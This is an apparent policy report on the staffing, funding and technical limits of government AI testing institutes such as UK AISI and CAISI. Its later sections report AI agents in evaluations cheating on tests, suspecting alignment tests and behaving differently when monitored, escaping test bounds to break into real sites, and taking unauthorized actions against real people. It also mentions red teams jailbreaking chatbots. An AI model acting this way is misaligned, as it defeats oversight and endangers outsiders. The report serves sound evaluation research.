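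The evidence is also limited, because it includes only one machine learning system and inadequate testing is hard to prove when the results are secret. The cases don't show that a lack of testers was usually the cause. A missing facility delayed the F-35's approval, but the minehunter was unreliable, the Patriot's weakness was known, and nobody outside the government can tell how well Maven was tested.

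## How much capacity do government AI institutes have?

Armed forces test systems they plan to use themselves. Since 2023, several governments have also set up institutes to test frontier models, general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Private companies build these models and decide when to release them.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is one of the largest of these bodies. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026) describes a test in which four of its experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then had an algorithm send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The institute tells developers about such weaknesses so they can fix them. Its staff also measure how well models can break into computer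 networks, help make chemical and biological weapons, and change people's political opinions.

The American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center. It evaluates models in many of the same fields, studies how attackers could hijack AI agents, and writes voluntary guidelines for industry. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar institutes, and the EU has its AI Office.

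UK AISI has no regulatory power, and companies work with CAISI voluntarily, so either institute could find a serious flaw in a model and be unable to stop its release. A drug regulator, by contrast, can keep a medicine off the market until it has seen the trials.

### Staff, money and powers

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | Roughly 100 (May 2026) | No number on its careers page (September 2026) |
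| Technical staff | More than 100 (June 2026) | No number on its careers page (September 2026) |
| Budget | £360 million in government backing (May 2026); about $80 million a year (November 2026) | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) |
| Computing | "Substantial", by its own undated description | Partner agencies lend technical infrastructure (2024) |
| Power over companies | None (May 2026) | None; companies take part voluntarily (September 2026) |
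| Examples of models tested | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024), Mythos (2026) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 (2024) |

The New York Times reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees in all, but the institute's own website claimed more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy, operations and strategy teams. The newspaper may have counted only the technical staff. By either count, the institute has grown quickly since May 2024, when it reported having just over 30 researchers. It was still recruiting in August 2026, when it advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*.

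NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams but gives no headcount. (CAISSI reports to the director of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute.) In 2024 the center set up a task force on national security testing with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories, and other agencies. Each was to lend expertise and infrastructure. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. CAISSI's own budget therefore understates the resources the US government can bring to a test, though it is unclear by how much.

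UK AISI's annual budget is about eight times CAISSI's $10 million, according to a November 2026 Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. That implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI, so the £360 million (about $480 million) looks like about six years of funding. Comparing that total with CAISSI's $10 million would exaggerate the gap, making the British budget look 48 times as large.

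The number of models tested would be a poor measure of capacity because the effort behind each test varies widely. The British and American institutes jointly evaluated Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the company announced the model. A simple count would give each of these three models the same weight as one run through a standard question set in an afternoon.

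The EU AI Office has the strongest legal position. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, and the European Commission can fine their makers. But the Office can make little use of its power to test models without enough staff and computers.

### How much Congress gave CAISSI

Figures linked to CAISI range from $10 million to $100 million, mostly because they measure different things. The $10 million comes from the explanatory statement that accompanied the fiscal 2026 spending law. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the statement as providing at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. The law, the U.S. Congress' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*, gives the statement the usual effect on how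 agencies allocate the money.

The $10 million is a maximum, although news stories usually present it as a fixed sum. The $55 million is for NIST's AI work as a whole, and the wording doesn't make clear whether CAISI may also draw on the other $45 million. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations, 2026) treated the $10 million as CAISI's share and asked Congress to increase funding for both NIST and the center.

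The larger figures come from a bill that would make the center permanent by law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee approved it unanimously in June. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

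Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million in fiscal 2026. The agency's research account grew by $392 million, but NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows that $405.3 million of the account went to projects chosen by members of Congress. The account's growth therefore doesn't show that NIST's testers had more to spend.

NIST's research account may now shrink. House appropriators proposed in May 2026 to cut NIST by $160 million, to around $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science* (2026). Those figures appear to refer to the research account alone, since NIST as a whole received $1.85 billion for 2026. The cut could fall entirely on projects requested by members of Congress and spare CAISI, or it could further reduce funding for the laboratories.

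### New names and departing directors

CAISSI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. Obernolte's bill, which predates the latest change, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

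Its leadership has changed even faster. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, so outsiders can no longer use them to tell how many models it is testing or how thoroughly. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

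CAISI also stopped recruiting. In December 2025 NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited applications from software engineers, AI researchers, biologists and cybersecurity experts. The careers page updated on September 30, 2026 lists all six teams as "not hiring at this time", although one still takes part in a research fellowship program. NIST gave no reason. September 30 is the last day of the federal fiscal year, so this could have been an ordinary year-end pause. The center may also have filled every post it could afford, or had no one with the authority to hire.

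Control of the center has been moving toward the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the center about six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

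### What the government can do in 30 days

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets up a separate route for testing. It requires several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

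The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. The order doesn't mention CAISI by name, but agencies must consult the commerce secretary through the director of NIST, and Reuters reported that the center has a role in testing models before deployment.

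The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary AI testing framework. It did not release the document or disclose which measures testers would use or when companies would start, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

Thirty days is long enough for a lot of automated testing. To show by the zero-failure rule that a model completes a certain network attack less than one time in a thousand, testers would need 2,995 attempts without a success. If each attempt takes five hours, 100 copies of the model running in parallel would finish in just over six days, compared with 300 days for the boat detector. The attempts also have to resemble what a skilled attacker would do, which is harder to achieve than running them.

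UK AISI's experience also suggests that a month of testing can be useful. Its red team needed only about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and extract hacking tips. That result proves that a weakness exists, but failing to find one in a month would be much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

The tighter limit may be the time of the people who set up the tests and interpret the results. For illustration, a 30-day window has about 21 working days. If this work takes a team ten working days per model, the team can handle two models in that time. If three companies each hand over a model in the same week, the team will finish the third after about six weeks. Repairs also take up part of the window, because the testers have to wait for the developer's fix and then check it.

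The window closes when trusted partners get the model. This may be well before the public does, so testers could keep working between the two releases, but the order doesn't guarantee them this extra time. The window is also "up to" 30 days, so it could last only ten. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not meet the threshold.

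The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to several possible gaps in the order: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also relies on existing appropriations and leaves it unclear which organizations should do some of the technical work. Staffing is therefore hard to judge, because some of the testers may be at the NSA, whose resources are not part of CAISI's $10 million.

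Another criticism is that the NSA helps set the threshold and then decides which models cross it. Mingyan Liu argued in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves no outsider with the expertise to catch mistakes, and proposed adding independent assessors. The agencies have a reason to keep the benchmark classified, since publishing its hacking tests could help attackers and developers who want to train for the test. But outsiders can't see whether 30 days was enough while the benchmark is secret.

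Companies may also be less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" implies. The Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers who know this can happen have good reason to cooperate.

### Who runs the models in joint tests

Institutes with few resources can join tests led by better-equipped ones. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined how much control this gives them. Their framework, PAAI, has four parts:

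- Power covers who decides what to test and how to score it (design authority), and who controls the computing, data, funding and model access (infrastructure authority).
- Access covers the terms on which an evaluator can use these resources, and for how long.
- Adequacy is whether the evaluation is rigorous and suits the place where people will use the model.
- Independence is whether the evaluator can choose a target, run the test, publish the results and repeat the work without someone else's approval.

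The researchers applied the framework to three exercises by an international network of ten institutes: a pilot in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and a test of AI agents in July 2025. They used the published reports to record whether each institute led any part of an exercise, designed something new, or only translated and analyzed, and whether it ran the models itself. There were 29 records instead of 30 because the United States did not join the third exercise. The table counts only the exercises in which an institute's role is known.

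| Institute | Ran models | Designed tests or methods | Led at least part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| United States | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| Kenya | None | 1 of 2 | None |
| Canada | None | None | None |

Singapore and Britain led parts of all three exercises and ran models in each. Kenya's part grew from labeling and analyzing answers in Kiswahili to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. There is no record that Kenya could have rerun them by itself.

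Who controls the scoring can matter. In the third exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers 15 to 41 percent of the time, depending on the scoring model, and disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the scoring. Adan and colleagues say they can't tell from the records whether this division of control caused the errors.

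A lack of money doesn't fully explain who ran the models. Canada is a rich country, but it has no more record of running them than Kenya does. Either country may have chosen its role, and a report on a joint exercise may leave out some of what the smaller participants did. The models in the first two exercises included Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, which anyone could download, so an institute with enough computing power could have run those without asking a company for permission.

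Adan and colleagues also studied 12 evaluation projects concerning Africa. When African teams designed the evaluation but didn't control the infrastructure, they were at most partly independent. The Uhura project, for example, tested OpenAI's models using free credits from OpenAI, and several of its authors worked for the company. Two projects in which African teams controlled both the design and the infrastructure reached high independence on small budgets: one needed about 20 hours on advanced processors, and the other used university computers and some paid cloud services. A Spanish-led study of fetal ultrasound did all its training on a single consumer graphics card, but the African hospitals only collected images.

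The researchers acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to repeat a test as part of independence. The cases still show that a little computing power can be enough when the evaluator controls it. Adan and colleagues call the lack of control a "control gap" and argue that more resources on the same terms would not close it.

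The framework has not yet been applied to evaluators in rich countries outside the joint exercises, but its rule would give even UK AISI, the best-funded institute, only partial infrastructure authority. An evaluator has full authority only if a provider can't withdraw the resources at will. UK AISI can buy computers, but it depends on Anthropic's cooperation to test a model like Mythos.

### Would more money be enough?

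President Trump's AI Action Plan gave CAISI 17 assignments, from evaluating biological risks to drafting voluntary standards. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including overhead, the $10 million allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. This is not an estimate of the center's actual staff. Obernolte said that $20 million would be too little for everything the bill asks of the center, but conceded that nobody yet knows how much it needs.

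Pay is a related problem that a larger budget would only partly solve. UK AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000, or about $195,000. Many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Matching $2 million offers for 50 people would cost $100 million a year, the entire sum that Obernolte proposed for CAISSI. But UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff without matching such offers, so some good researchers will take a large pay cut for a few years if the work is interesting enough.

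CAISI has fewer people to choose from than UK AISI because it employs only US citizens, whereas an American leads UK AISI's red team. Anyone who works on the NSA's classified benchmark will also need a security clearance, which more funding can't replace. Obernolte's bill would cap the number of "critical technical experts" that CAISI can hire. An amendment to lift the cap had the same outcome as the one on funding.

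The turnover among CAISSI's directors probably hurt recruitment and planning. But UK AISI kept testing and hiring with only an interim director in May 2026. An institute can probably manage for some months without a permanent head if its senior staff stay and know what the government wants from them. CAISSI, however, lost two directors within months while its name and reporting lines were also changing.

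More money wouldn't change the terms on which companies provide access. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget but still doesn't receive information about how developers train their leading models. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but they didn't cover every frontier developer. A good reputation can help, because companies are more likely to share a model with testers who find real faults and protect confidential information.

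The end of public reports is the hardest change to explain by the budget, because publishing a finished report costs little compared with doing the tests. Congress set the center's allocation for fiscal 2026 in January, and the center stopped publishing in the same fiscal year. Possible reasons include classification, the lack of a permanent director and a political decision, but the administration has not said which applies. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down findings in deference to the technology industry.

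Supporters of closer ties to the White House argue that such ties could give the center more prominence and perhaps more funding. A White House official also told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. This argument is reasonable, because testers have a better chance of influencing a release if their findings reach the president's staff quickly than if their reports are held up in another department. Congress would still have to approve any new money, but a request backed by the president should do better than one from a small unit within NIST.

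An institute can be close to political leaders and still publish research, as UK AISI does. It advertises its direct lines to the prime minister's office, and its chief technology officer has also served as the prime minister's AI adviser. It does share some results only with certain companies and government agencies. If CAISSI gets more money but publishes nothing, officials may be better informed about new models, while researchers outside the government will have no way to check its work.

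## What limits the testing of frontier models besides staff and money?

More money alone would not get CAISI or UK AISI better access to companies' models. Testers also need tests hard enough to be informative, a way to tell whether a model has shown its real abilities and behavior, and an environment that keeps the model from doing harm during testing. In 2026, UK AISI had trouble with all of these.

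### What outside testers get to see

The simplest kind of access is querying, in which a tester sends prompts and reads the answers, as any customer can. If a model refuses a thousand requests for help with a cyberattack, the tester can't tell why. Training may have made the model reliably cautious, or the company may have added a filter that a differently worded request would get past. The model may also have detected that the requests were a test.

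Other kinds of access can help to tell these explanations apart.

| What the tester gets | What it can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Whether the model helps, fails or refuses on these prompts | Why |
| Answers with the company's filters off | What someone who got past the filters could do | Whether the filters work |
| The reasoning the model writes before it answers | Whether it misread the task or suspected a test | Anything it worked out without writing it down |
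| The model's internals, meaning its learned numbers and the signals inside it as it runs | Whether a little extra training brings out hidden abilities | What most of the signals mean |
| Company records and interviews with staff | Whether test questions were in the training data, and whether the tested version is the one on sale | Anything the company leaves out |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use. When a company shares more, it usually writes a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees. The company can then influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluators publish.

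Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At level 1, the best that anyone does today, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Level 2, the proposed near-term goal for the leading companies, requires more confidential information and covers the company as a whole, including how it uses its models internally. At level 4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important, but Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

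More evaluators would therefore do little to improve access. Moving from level 1 to level 2 depends largely on companies agreeing to give more access, and moving beyond level 2 requires research. Brundage and colleagues also want many more auditors. Several in the group work for organizations that evaluate models and would benefit from the change, but their account of current practice fits what is known about UK AISI, which, according to Shepp News, gets its access through voluntary agreements.

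UK AISI has better access than most evaluators. It can test some models with the developers' filters off, which helps it tell whether a model fails a task because it lacks the ability or because the filters block it.

Companies have good reason to be careful about sharing a model's internals, because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards, and the company could never get the copy back. Each additional evaluator with a copy increases the risk of a leak. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few auditors on the company's premises, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. That would reduce the risk but limit how many people can examine the material.

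### Four days in November

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI published its safety documentation for the model on November 17. Comparable dates for other recent models are hard to find, so it is unclear whether four days is typical. The dates may also cover only the hacking test that the article describes, not all of the institute's work with the model.

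Four days is much less than the maximum of 30 that American testers can get under Executive Order 14409. In that hacking test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours. Twelve runs of that length would take almost eight days one after another, so the institute must have run several at once. Parallel runs work well when testers only want more attempts at the same task, but they often need to study one run before they can design the next. In four days, they could fit six consecutive runs of that length if they didn't pause to study the results. With the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which took a median of 42.6 hours, they could fit only two.

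Extra evaluators would help somewhat. A night shift could read results while the first team slept, and a separate team could test for biological risks at the same time. But more staff can't shorten a 42-hour run, and only the company can extend the testing window, which it has a commercial reason not to do.

The institute published its findings on December 1, two weeks after OpenAI published its documentation. OpenAI may well have seen the findings privately before the launch. Everyone else could still use them to help defend networks, but they came too late to inform a debate about whether to release the model.

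The findings also apply to a slightly different product from the one released. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI said it launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cybersecurity help and extra vetting for people who want broader access. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as a company changes the model or the software around it. Longer testing before release would not solve this problem.

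### Tests that models outgrow

UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into on its own. It has to plan the attack, carry out many steps in order and recover when one fails. Once every new model can break into a range, testers can no longer use that range to tell how much further the models' abilities go.

One of the institute's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a small, weakly defended company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, and the builders deliberately left a way in. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version succeeded in 6 of 10, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported, and also broke into a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. That made it the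 first model to clear all the ranges the institute then had, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

UK AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, follows many standard security practices and has no deliberately planted vulnerabilities. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra broke in on all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra on all 12 of its own. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

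The conditions favored the models in several ways. A setup mistake gave them more access to internal systems than the institute intended, so although they had no login credentials, they in effect started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The institute tested them without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the network's software lacked the latest security updates and one built-in protection was off because it didn't work well on simulated machines. The network had automated defenses, but nobody was watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search through.

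The testers can be 95 percent confident, by the exact form of the zero-failure rule, that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network under these conditions is at least 78 percent. They don't know how often it would succeed from outside the network, without the accidental foothold, or how often a security team would catch it. The next version of the range will test the two starting points separately.

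The institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or human help could make the models more effective. That is right about the models' ability on this network, but a real company with alert defenders might defend itself better than Zero Energy did.

### What a harder range costs

The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. For example, five specialists at $250,000 a year each would cost about $520,000 over five months. Running the test costs far less. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs come to about $2,000 of model use, at the median of $168 per successful run.

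The time it takes to build a cyber range may be a bigger problem than the money. In February 2026 UK AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It had estimated eight months the previous November, and the next models beat even the faster trend. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, a range that is slightly too hard for models when work on it begins will be well within their abilities five months later.

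Suppose the builders instead aim for tasks four times as long as today's models can manage. Models would catch up in 9.4 months, so the range would be useful for a little over four months after it opened. (This is only a rough guide, because task length isn't the same as difficulty. The institute itself can't put a number on how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier range.)

More evaluators would help here because several teams could build ranges at once. Even if each range still took five months, a new one could open every month or two. Institutes can also buy ranges. SpecterOps advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, as well as custom ones, in *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

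Making the ranges realistic would also take more people. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its earlier ranges lacked active defenders and any penalty for setting off alerts. One human defender would need about 185 hours to watch 12 runs of 15.4 hours each, and nearly 470 hours to watch 11 runs at GPT-6 Astra's pace. But at some point builders will struggle to design a network that the best models can't break into, and more builders of the same skill won't change that.

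Models have not yet reached the top score on some other tests. The evaluation company Irregular asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium ones, 39 percent of the Hard ones and none of the Elite ones. The higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that people are not very good at predicting what a model will find difficult. But Astra, which is made by OpenAI, had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, SecurityWeek reported. Testers who have models search real software for unknown flaws don't need to invent hard problems, but they must protect what they learn about flaws that have not been fixed.

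A test can still show progress after models have outgrown it. GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor both have perfect scores on the Zero Energy range, but Astra took about a third as long to break in and cost less than half as much. UK AISI says the result supports OpenAI's own rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the company's top risk category. The case for releasing them can no longer rest on a claim that they lack the ability to attack a hardened network, so it has to rest on safeguards and on who gets access.

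### Getting a model to show its full ability

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have given it enough time, the right tools or clear instructions. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to perform at its best. It matters because an attacker who has months to experiment may find a way of using the model that testers missed in four days.

Computing is the easiest part of this to measure. UK AISI reported in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent may use changes its measured ability, and even how fast the best models appear to be improving. When Mythos attacked the small network, its results were still getting better at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

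The institute's 4.7-month estimate came from shorter tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Its cheapest run cost about $50, which suggests it used about 22 million tokens if the price per token was the same. Under the 2.5 million limit, the model would probably have failed all 12 attempts, and the testers might have reported that it couldn't break into a hardened network.

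GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy also don't prove much about what it can do. The institute notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Money eases this limit directly, because it buys tokens. More evaluators should help too, since only one of them has to find an ability to show that the model has it. If five teams work independently and each has a 30 percent chance of finding the approach that works, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one finds it. In practice the gain would be smaller, because evaluators read the same research and use much of the same software.

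Extra testing is less certain to help if a model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers may then see the same poor performance however many prompts they try. In late 2025 UK AISI published the results of a contest that tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

Test results can also overstate a model's abilities. In July 2026 UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For instance, a model that gets the answer through an error in the test counts as a success without having shown the skill the test was meant to measure. To catch this, someone has to check how the model reached each answer, which is slow when a single run uses 73 million tokens. A few more careful readers would make these results more reliable.

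### When a model suspects a test

Another limit is that tests of a model's behavior may not show how it will act when people use it for real work. Evaluators put the model in a made-up situation and watch what it does, which works only if it acts the same way in real use. If it can tell that the situation is made up, it may behave well only because it is being tested.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96 percent of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, not how capable it is.

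The 96 percent figure covers cases where the model considered that it might be in a test, which doesn't show that it concluded it was in one or that it changed its behavior. It would help to know how often the same model considers this during ordinary work. If it does so in 90 percent of real tasks, it isn't distinguishing tests from real work very well. The figure could also be too low, because the model may suspect a test without writing that down.

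Models' behavior may also limit testing. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, says models sometimes performed differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them.

A cautious evaluator might therefore count only the cases in which the model showed no suspicion. Suppose a team runs 3,000 independent scenarios and sees no bad behavior. By the zero-failure rule, bad behavior should occur in less than 0.1 percent of cases. But if the model suspected a test in 96 percent of the scenarios, only 120 remain, and those can rule out only rates above about 2.5 percent. To restore the 0.1 percent limit, the team would need to run about 75,000 scenarios. Even then, the 3,000 or so that raised no suspicion might be unusual in some other way, such as being very short or easy.

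More evaluators running the same kinds of tests would therefore add little, though better tests might help more. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has also said its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, and notes that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal a test. Removing these clues is difficult. In an experiment that UK AISI described in April 2026, an AI agent inside one of the institute's closed test environments worked out the institute's name and the identity of a human operator, despite initial countermeasures.

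Another option is to rely less on made-up situations. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and while its own staff use them for real work. Outside evaluators can do this only if the company gives them access. Researchers could also look inside a model for signs that it has recognized a test, but this requires access to the internals and better methods of reading them.

### Test environments that can contain the model

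Evaluators test dangerous abilities by trying to bring them out, often with safety filters off, so they need an environment that keeps the effects from reaching anyone else. Several of these environments failed to do this in 2026. In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation went beyond the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

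In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

UK AISI had its own incident in July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two cyber ranges. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. This happened in 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was alert.

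Nine in 43, or about 21 percent, is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 misbehaves. Some agents used what earlier ones had left online, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task look impossible to complete without going out of bounds. The institute said the error didn't fully explain the behavior, because agents sometimes acted the same way with correct instructions.

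The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, because a human attacker would have it, so they had not escaped. It had also turned off the developers' filters to measure what the models could do. Both practices were common, but the institute admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved.

The activity began on July 25, and the institute's general security monitoring detected it on July 28. No system monitored the evaluation itself as it ran. Staff contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

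UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes, described in its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It tightened its controls on internet access, which staff now have to justify for each evaluation. It began monitoring evaluations in real time. It also reviewed its test design, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and added checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

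The institute was ready to resume most testing at the start of October, about two months after the incident. During that time, security rather than the number of evaluators limited its most sensitive testing. The repairs also took staff time, since several teams worked on them with help from the NCSC. The institute could still study some dangerous behavior in simulation, and it published results from such work on GPT-6 Astra in late September.

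More evaluators could make this security problem worse if they work at new organizations, because each organization would be another place running powerful models with their filters off. A university group might have an excellent idea for a test but no security staff to run it safely. Hiring security engineers at institutes that already do this testing would probably help more.

Safer test environments can also make the other problems harder to solve. The models had no internet access during the Zero Energy test. This protected outsiders, but a real attacker would use the internet, so the result may understate what the models can do. Evaluators can test an agent's behavior on the web with copies of websites, but stale pages and a lack of other visitors give the agent more clues that it is being tested.

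## Can an assurance case justify fielding when testing is limited?

Officials rarely get as much testing as they would like, so they often have to make fielding decisions on partial evidence. An assurance case explains why that evidence is enough for one stated use, so that others can check the reasoning before anyone relies on the system.

### Claims, context, argument, evidence and doubts

Claims are statements that can be true or false, such as "the detector alerts the bridge to at least 95 percent of small boats". The context is the set of conditions under which a claim applies, such as the ships, cameras and weather. Evidence includes trial reports and data logs, and the argument is the explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

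Engineers call a reason to doubt the argument a defeater. A rebutting defeater suggests that the claim is false, as a missed boat in a trial would. An undercutting defeater undermines the evidence's support for the claim. If every trial boat turned out to be bright orange, the trial results would still be accurate, but they would provide little evidence about gray boats.

Engineers usually draw an assurance case as a tree. The Object Management Group's *Mappings from existing industrial notations for assurance cases* treats Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as one of the two most popular notations. In GSN, rectangles hold claims, circles hold references to evidence, and parallelograms explain how a claim breaks down into smaller ones. An oval marked "A" holds an assumption, and a hollow diamond marks a claim that nobody has supported yet. The arrows may not form a loop, so a claim can't end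 up supporting itself.

Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) uses fewer symbols than Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The author connects each claim to its support with a short argument for why the step holds. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees, which work much like CAE, as a simplified version of GSN.

An assurance case can be clearly diagrammed and still contain a bad argument. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a guide for safety engineers, warns that using the notation does not establish that an argument is true. According to iTeh Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard on assurance cases specifies terms and a structure but sets no requirements for the quality of the content.

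### A case for the boat detector

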